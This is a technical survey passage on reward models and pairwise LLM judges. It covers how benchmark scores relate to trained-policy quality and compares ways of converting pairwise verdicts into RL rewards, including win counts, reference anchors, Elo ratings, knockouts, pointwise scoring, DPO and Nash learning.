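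A reward model's benchmark score only partly predicts how useful it is in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models helped less, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached.

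The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, which produced much worse policies even when they had one of the highest scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the top model itself.

*Reward Reasoning Model* also suggests that a judge's accuracy matters less above a certain level. Three judges labelled preference pairs that were used to train the same policy with DPO. The policy scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, before training. It scored 51.9 after training with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with RRM-7B's and 55.4 with RRM-32B's, with margins of error of two to three points. RRM-7B's labels worked at least as well as GPT-4o's, although RRM-7B scores lower on RewardBench (82.2% against 86.7%).

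Frick and colleagues tested the link with human judges. They had nine reward models score the same 128,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used each model's scores to build a dataset for DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained policies and three models without this training, casting 12,190 votes in September 2024. The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original Llama model's 1178, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained using scores from the Skywork model that did so well on RewardBench.

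RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor, ahead of the measures of confidence. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for PPE. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which makes it more likely that one would correlate well by chance. And they chose reward models that were already good at RewardBench, so the scores varied little, which limited what they could predict. The experiment is a good reason not to choose among top models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that a poor score can be ignored.

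### Pairs chosen because models disagree

Most reward models agree on easy pairs, so these pairs do little to separate them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for the pairs on which models disagree most. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from six existing tests, collected five responses to each, and had ten reward models score them all. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they measured the disagreement between models $A$ and $B$ about responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ as

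$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|.$$

If reward model $A$ scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.4 while $B$ scores them 0.3 and 0.7, the disagreement is $|0.5 - (-0.4)| = 0.9$. Ten reward models make 45 matches, and each match used the ten pairs on which its two models disagreed most, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better, and on a sample of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

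The ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 in 2025 with 84.1%, came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of the pairs. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the model from the reversal above, came first with 91.6%.

When two models choose opposite responses, one must lose, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%, so a score of 24.9% here does not mean that the model is usually wrong. The ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and responses, but it may partly reflect how each model spreads its scores. If a few extreme scores squeeze the rest of a model's scores together, its preferences will seem weak. The selected pairs will then be ones on which its opponent has a strong preference, which gives the opponent an advantage.

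Some disagreements may also be matters of taste. In one published example, both answers explain that lemmings do not follow each other off cliffs, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. The results show that these reward models differ a great deal on unusual pairs, but they do not show that the competition's ranking is correct.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

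In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the 21 judges from the previous section on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, excluding pairs that people labelled as ties.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
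| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 92.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. MT-Bench hardly separates these judges. All 21 scored between 78.8% and 85.1%, and the ceiling set by human disagreement is not much higher. Many of the changes in rank therefore depend on MT-Bench differences too small to mean much. On JudgeBench, where the labels are based on correctness, scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%.

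Norman and colleagues also warn that accuracy overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 84.9% but a kappa of only 0.51, a gap they attribute to chance agreement. With three equally likely outcomes, though, that accuracy would give a kappa of 0.77. The kappa figure probably includes ties, on which judges and people often disagree, while the accuracy figure excludes them.

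### The latest standings

JudgeBench scores have gone out of date quickly. In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports accuracies of 59% to 64% for reward models. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost solved the benchmark, even with its built-in reasoning switched off. The best judges now make so few errors on JudgeBench and RewardBench that neither benchmark distinguishes well between them.

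A newer test, *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), leaves more room for improvement. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. The researchers first rated the answers with scoring rules or a language model, using criteria from legal annotators, and kept a pair only if a human check agreed. Each model's score is its average accuracy over both orders of the two answers, or its plain accuracy if it scores each answer separately.

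| Model | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | General language model | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General language model | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 70.9% |
| RRM-7B | Generative reward model | 69.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B | Generative reward model | 68.2% |
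| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General language model | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General language model | 65.8% |

The researchers conclude that strong general models are the most reliable judges of legal answers and that reward models transfer less well. Size explains much of this difference, because the reward models have at most 8 billion parameters and the leading general models are probably far larger. But Skywork's two reward models beat the general models they came from, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, by 2.4 and 3.5 points, and RM-R1 beat the model it came from, Qwen2.5-7B, by 2.4. Training on preferences from other subjects seems to have helped a little with law, but much less than starting from a stronger model.

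## Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every response, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two. GRPO, for example, samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and compares each response's reward with the group's average. A scalar reward model scores each response separately. With a pairwise judge, the developer has to choose which responses to compare and then convert the results into numbers.

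Comparing every pair of eight responses takes $8 \times 7/2 = 28$ comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Other schemes need fewer.

| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 responses | For 32 responses | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference response | 8 | 32 | Probability of beating the reference |
| Three fixed reference responses | 24 | 96 | Number of references beaten |
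| All pairs, one order | 28 | 496 | Number of wins |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 992 | Number of wins |
| Knockout | 7 | 31 | One winner |

The amount of computation matters because the judge repeats this work for every prompt at every training step, and a single comparison may take hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Many developers therefore show the judge each pair in only one order, chosen at random, which turns position bias into noise that partly averages out over a response's comparisons.

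Comparing each of $m$ responses with $n$ references takes $mn$ comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses takes $m(m-1)/2$. Using references therefore takes fewer comparisons only if $n < (m-1)/2$, which for eight responses means at most three references.

### The probability of beating one reference

The simplest conversion compares each response with a single reference and uses the probability of the winning letter as the reward. *RRC*, published in August 2026, tested this with a reference that the current policy generates by always choosing the most probable next token. With this reward, the paper's generative judge lost most of its advantage over a scalar model.

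The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares the policy's responses to 805 requests with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of requests on which the judge prefers the policy's response, corrected for length. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 30.5% when it learned from the scalar model and 31.4% when it learned from the generative judge's probabilities.

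The paper attributes the problem to the probabilities, which written reasoning pushes close to 0 or 1. The researchers found that 42.3% of the probabilities from a related judge, which reads one response at a time, were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. A decent answer and an excellent one can therefore both score 0.99 against a weak reference.

GRPO makes this worse because only the relative distances between rewards in a group matter. If all eight responses beat the reference, with probabilities between 0.990 and 0.998, their advantages are as large as if the probabilities had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so tiny differences in the judge's confidence strongly affect the policy update.

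A judge that gives only a letter has less extreme probabilities than one that reasons first, but it loses the benefit of reasoning. The two did about equally well in the same tests. Comparing each response with a single reference makes sense mainly when the budget allows only one comparison per response.

### Counting wins

Ranking-Based Reward Construction, the method that gives *RRC* its name, ignores the probabilities and uses only the verdicts. In its first version, self-competitive ranking, the judge compares all pairs in the group, and a response's reward is proportional to its number of wins:

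$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. If the judge ranks the wine-stain responses A, B, C, their counts are 2, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Win counts preserve the order of the responses but not how far apart they are. If a lightly reworded copy of A replaces B and the judge happens to prefer the original, the counts are still 2, 1 and 0, so the original gets an advantage of +1.22 and the copy gets zero. Scores of 1.2, 1.19 and −0.5 would have given advantages of +0.71, +0.70 and −1.41.

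The paper argues that win counts reflect how much better one response is, because a much better response beats more rivals, but this holds only relative to the other responses in the group. If the verdicts contain no cycle, eight responses always receive the counts 7 down to 0, one each, even when all eight are nearly identical and their order is mostly chance.

GRPO's normalisation cancels any common multiplier, so the constant $\alpha$ has little effect on its own, but it matters when the pairwise reward is combined with another reward. When the policy reasons before answering, the paper adds 1 for a response in the required format and sets $\alpha = 0.1$. Results were stable for values from 0.05 to 0.5 and worsened above 1. The paper attributes the decline to amplified noise, but a more likely cause is that large values of $\alpha$ make the pairwise reward outweigh the format reward.

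#### Fixed references

The second version, anchor-guided ranking, compares each response with several fixed reference responses, which the paper calls anchors, and counts how many it beats. A reference model writes the anchors before training. Two equally good responses can now receive the same reward, because they can beat the same anchors. The anchors also don't change as the policy improves, so a higher count means a better response, not just weaker competition.

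The drawback is that once the policy improves enough for all its responses to a prompt to beat every reference, the rewards are all equal and training on that prompt stops. The developer then needs stronger references.

In the main experiments, this version used eight references for eight responses. That takes 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 for all pairs, although the paper presents this version as the one that needs less computation. Performance rose with the number of references at first, then levelled off or fell slightly at 256, perhaps because many of the references were nearly the same.

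#### Repairing cycles

When the verdicts on three responses form a cycle, each response has one win and all three get equal rewards. *RRC* repairs this by asking the judge about each pair several times and using the votes as weights. Suppose eight votes per pair give these results:

- Response 1 beats response 2 by 7 to 1.
- Response 2 beats response 3 by 6 to 2.
- Response 3 beats response 1 by 5 to 3.

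The procedure first accepts the result with the largest majority, that 1 is better than 2. It then accepts that 2 is better than 3. Together these imply that 1 is better than 3, so it discards the third result, which contradicts this and has the narrowest majority. The final ranking is 1, 2, 3, and the rewards are proportional to 2, 1 and 0.

The aim, known as the Kemeny rule, is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. This ranking contradicts $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$ of the 24 votes, and every other ranking contradicts more. For larger groups, checking every ranking would take too long (eight responses already have 40,320 possible rankings), so the step-by-step procedure only approximates the best one.

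#### What the policy gained

The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each kind of reward. The table shows results for policies that reason before they answer, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 difficult requests and uses the same kind of comparison as AlpacaEval 2. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training time |
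|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 55.4% | 38.8% | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Letter probability, with reasoning | 35.8% | 7.8% | 51.4% | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Letter probability, no reasoning | 35.1% | 8.0% | 52.9% | 43.6% | – |
| Wins over the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 55.1% | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins over the group, eight votes, cycles repaired | 40.0% | 10.4% | 57.3% | 47.4% | 15.2 hours |
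| Wins over eight references | 39.4% | 11.0% | 55.4% | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins over eight references, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 56.9% | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

The paper's headline gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. The lower figures are for the best ranking method, and the higher ones are for the better of the two probability rewards on each test. Both methods use eight votes per comparison. With single verdicts, using references still gave 39.4% and 11.0%, so most of the gain does not depend on voting.

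The gain from counting wins also does not come mainly from asking the judge more often. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, giving the reference method the same number of queries raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.4% to only 32.8%, while counting wins scored 36.4%. On MATH-500, however, the extra queries brought the reference method to 45.2%, almost level with the 45.6% from counting wins.

The evidence for the cycle repair is weaker. Removing the repair lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger, but a score based on 805 requests has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

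It is also puzzling that training took less time with references than with all pairs, even though using references required more comparisons. The paper attributes this to the references being ready in advance, but comparing all pairs needs no references. The reason may be that a response can be compared with the references as soon as it is finished, whereas comparing all pairs means waiting for the other responses in the group.

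Counting wins within the group works well for small groups because it needs no extra responses and no fitting. Comparing against reference responses becomes more useful for large groups, since the number of pairs in a group grows much faster than the number of responses.

### Ratings from an incomplete set of matches

A developer can also compare only some of the pairs and estimate a rating for each response from the results. Chess federations do this with the Elo system, which predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

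$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit, so one point of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is unexpected. If two players start at 1000 and the largest possible change is 32, the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984.

Bradley–Terry ratings add little to win counts when every pair of responses has been compared equally often. The fit sets each response's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, so the ratings put the responses in the same order as the win counts and change only the spacing. Ratings become useful when some pairs have not been compared. A response that was compared only with the best in the group and lost has a win rate of zero, as does one that was compared only with the worst and lost, but the first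 should be rated higher.

*Reward Reasoning Model* used Elo ratings as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy. For each of eight responses to a prompt, the researchers drew four random opponents, had RRM-32B judge the matches, and passed the ratings to GRPO. Although the prompts had no reference answers, the policy's accuracy on two tests of knowledge and science rose steadily during training. The schedule was wasteful because eight responses form only 28 different pairs, so at least four of the 32 matches repeated a pair.

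#### Where a checker gives no signal

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament to supplement a checker. In mathematics, a program can mark each final answer right or wrong, but GRPO provides no training signal when all eight answers in a group get the same mark. This happened in more than two fifths of the paper's groups. Many systems discard such groups, but Reasoning Arena has a judge compare the written solutions, so that a rigorous solution can beat one that reached the right answer with a gap in its argument. If all eight are wrong, a sensible attempt can beat a guess.

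The matches start before the policy has finished writing all eight solutions. Each new solution meets the current best, median and worst of those already finished. The second solution has only one possible opponent and the third has two, while the other five have three each, so the total is

$$1 + 2 + 5 \times 3 = 18$$

matches instead of 28. The system then fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. A penalty on large ratings keeps an undefeated solution from getting an infinite one.

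The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and averaged its scores on six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward | Judge calls per judged group | Share of groups judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 0 | 0% | 46.3 |
| Tournament for every group | 28 | 100% | 51.6 |
| Checker, with separate scores when marks are equal | 8 | 47% | 51.3 |
| Checker, with all pairs when marks are equal | 28 | 45% | 53.5 |
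| Checker, with 18 matches when marks are equal | 18 | 43% | 53.9 |

The incomplete tournament did as well as the complete one, so the ten missing matches evidently added little information. Using the judge for every group was worse than using it only when the checker gave no signal, as expected, since the checker is more reliable. The policy also had to write about half as many solutions per training step, because training no longer discarded whole groups.

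Some of the gain may come from the judge's size. The main judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, has 685 billion parameters, so the small policy learned from a far stronger model's judgements. Two smaller judges also improved on the checker alone, but both had well over 100 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence for adding a strong judge to a checker, but weaker evidence that a judge of the policy's own size would help.

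### Knockout for choosing one response

A knockout tournament compares responses in random pairs and advances only the winners. Each comparison eliminates one response, so eight responses need seven comparisons over three rounds.

A knockout tournament among eight responses gives a poor reward for training. Four of them lose in the first round, and the tournament doesn't rank those four against each other. Even if every verdict is correct, the second-best response reaches the final only four times in seven, because otherwise it is in the same half of the draw as the best and loses to it earlier. A single wrong verdict can also eliminate the best response. If it wins each match with probability 0.8, it wins all three rounds only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time.

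When the aim is just to pick one good response for a user, a knockout is the natural choice, because eliminating a good response does little harm if another good one wins. *Reward Reasoning Model* compared knockouts with Elo ratings on mathematics problems with eight candidate solutions each. RRM-32B's choices were right 90.0% of the time with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. For RRM-7B, the figures were 88.2% and 88.5%.

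A knockout needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. With 32 candidates per question, a knockout takes 31 comparisons and judging every pair takes 496. Across three tests of knowledge, mathematics and science, RRM-32B's knockout chose a correct answer 77.4% of the time. The scalar Skywork model, which scores each candidate once, did so 55.8% of the time. Most of this difference probably comes from how well the two models judge such answers, since Skywork also did badly on pairs from the same tests.

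### Training on pairs but scoring responses singly

The opposite approach is to train a generative judge on pairs but have it score each response separately. Eight responses then need only eight judgements.

*J1*'s pointwise variant uses the simplest reward. The judge scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and both judgements earn a reward of 1 if the chosen response scores higher. Training therefore requires a label for which response is preferred, but no correct score for either one.

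On the checkable part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored the correct response higher in 53.8% of pairs and tied the two in 9.4%. The most consistent pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs, and its verdict changed with the order on 28.7%. The paper concludes that the pointwise judge is better, but the comparison counts every changed verdict as an error. If ties and changed verdicts each count as half a point, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. At 70 billion parameters, both judges reach about 72%. Scoring responses singly was therefore about as accurate on this test as comparing them in pairs.

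#### IRPM

*IRPM* compares groups of scores during training. The judge writes four critiques with scores for the chosen response and four for the rejected one. Each judgement of the chosen response then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if its score exceeds } \bar{s}_{\text{rejected}} + \delta, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{rejected}}$ is the average score of the rejected response. Judgements of the rejected response earn +1 when they fall at least $\delta$ below the chosen response's average. The margin $\delta$ is 0 for pairs that annotators marked "better" and 1 for "much better", and the developers leave out weaker preferences.

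Suppose the rejected response scores 5 on average, and four critiques of the chosen response give it scores of 7, 6.5, 4.5 and 8. With $\delta = 0$, the rewards are +1, +1, −1 and +1. GRPO normalises these rewards within the group, so training discourages the critique that led to 4.5.

Using the average Bradley–Terry probability as the reward made training collapse, although it seems more natural. That reward keeps rising as the scores move further apart, even after their order is right, so the judge's scores became more and more extreme until training failed.

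The main weakness of scoring responses separately is ties, which occurred on 8.2% of benchmark pairs with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Averaging eight scores per response reduced the tie rate to 0.47%. Trained on the same 21,000 pairs, IRPM averaged 77.1% over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for a scalar Bradley–Terry model. The pairwise judge scored higher than IRPM on RM-Bench (84.3% to 79.6%) but lower on JudgeBench (71.1% to 74.6%).

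The researchers also timed a full run with each kind of judge, on the same data and hardware.

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Total | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 seconds |

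IRPM takes longer to train than the pairwise judge, but it more than makes up that time when training the first policy and would save another 61 hours on a second. The scalar model still takes by far the least time. With IRPM as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Averaging four scores per response, which uses about as many judgements as RRM's 32 matches, raised this to 56.6%, higher than policies trained with RRM and RM-R1.

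#### Shared criteria

A judge that sees one response at a time may apply different standards to each. It might praise response A to the wine-stain question for its detail and response B for its brevity. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the judge write the criteria from the prompt alone. The judge then scores every response against that list, so eight responses require nine texts, one for the criteria and one for each response.

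Judging all responses by shared criteria improved scores even without additional training. On RewardBench 2, which has four responses per prompt, Qwen3-Max scored 76.7% with no explicit criteria, 78.8% with separate criteria for each response and 79.8% with shared criteria.

Hu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 5,700 pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four lists of criteria and uses each list to score both responses twice. The reward for a list is the share of comparisons between these scores in which the chosen response's score is higher. If the chosen response scores 8 and 6 under one list, and the rejected response scores 7 and 5, the chosen response wins three of the four comparisons and the list's reward is 0.75. Each evaluation gets a similar reward based on its own comparisons, so the judge learns both to write useful criteria and to apply them.

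Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with this judge as the reward raised its score on the original Arena-Hard from 66.5 to 77.6, about level with an untrained 14-billion-parameter policy. A similar judge without shared criteria raised it to 72.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy's score rose from 14.4 to 49.1 with shared criteria and to 39.9 without them. Language models judge these tests, so part of such a large rise may come from the policy learning what language models in general favour.

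Separate scoring suits long training runs, large groups, and tasks in which responses arrive one at a time, with nothing to compare them with. A pairwise judge is worth the extra computation when the responses are so close that separate scores would often tie.

### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can also skip rewards and train the policy on the verdicts themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, does this with the loss that some teams use to train judges on good and bad critiques. Its derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a high reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible policy for a reward $r$ is

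$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term would be very hard to compute, since it involves every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The difference can be computed from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the two responses. Training can therefore adjust the policy until these implied rewards predict the labels.

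Suppose a model can write only two responses to the wine-stain question, A and B, and starts by writing each half the time. Annotators prefer A in 69% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes A 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A become $e^{8}$ to 1, and the policy writes A 99.97% of the time.

The penalty works only if the labels reflect that uncertainty. If every label for this pair favours A, as happens when the judge never changes its verdict, the loss keeps falling as B becomes less likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. Developers therefore usually stop training after a few passes through the data.

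DPO suits a pairwise judge well because it needs only one comparison per prompt, made before training starts. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, labels for 80,000 prompts were enough for the large improvement on Arena-Hard. Comparing all pairs of eight responses to each of the 7,500 prompts in *RRC* takes 210,000 comparisons per pass through the data.

DPO's weakness is that the responses in the dataset soon stop resembling what the policy writes. In *RRC*, DPO on the HelpSteer3 pairs, which other models had written, scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.7% for reinforcement learning with win counts. Repeatedly collecting new pairs from the current policy narrows this difference but requires running the judge again each time. DPO is the natural choice for a developer who already has a good set of pairs or cannot afford to run a judge throughout training.

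### Pairwise policy optimisation

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps reinforcement learning but updates the policy from two responses at a time. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent responses to the same prompt, the gradient of the expected reward equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1) - \nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big)\Big].$$

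The update makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts cancel. GRPO also removes these offsets by subtracting the group's average reward, but standard PPO does not.

The original method takes the difference in reward between two responses from a scalar reward model. A pairwise judge could supply this difference directly, as +1 if $y_1$ wins and −1 if $y_2$ wins. Eight responses then form four pairs and need only four comparisons, fewer than a knockout. But the rewards are noisy, because each depends on a single opponent. The method is a natural choice when the policy's responses take a lot of compute to generate and a developer wants only two per prompt.

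When rewards come from verdicts instead of score differences, the policy learns to beat its own current responses. This works if the responses have a consistent order, but circular preferences can make the policy cycle between them. In the example of the three lentil soup recipes, two of three people prefer the quick recipe to the cheap one, the cheap one to the tasty one, and the tasty one to the quick one. If the policy mostly writes the quick recipe, the tasty one wins more often, so the policy moves towards it. Then the cheap recipe starts to win, and after that the quick one again.

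### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) changes the goal so that a cycle no longer causes trouble. It treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preferred response wins. The aim is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

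This is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. For the soups, the solution is to write each recipe a third of the time. Against the quick recipe, this mixture wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the same holds against the other two. A policy that always writes one recipe would lose two thirds of the time to one of the others.

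To reach the equilibrium, their algorithm trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the starting model, which reduces the circling. They proved that the policy converges in a simplified setting with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and tried the method on text summaries. The judge has to compare responses in pairs because separate scores for each response cannot represent a cycle of preferences.

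The method does not protect minorities in general. If a fixed 60% of people prefer the detailed answer, the equilibrium without a penalty is still to give that answer every time. Mixing responses helps only when no response beats all the others.

How often that happens is uncertain. In tests with a single judge and a single criterion, few cycles remained after researchers corrected for order, so win counts or ratings would lose little information in such cases. Nash learning is a more natural choice when the labels combine judgments from people with different tastes or criteria, as in the soup example.
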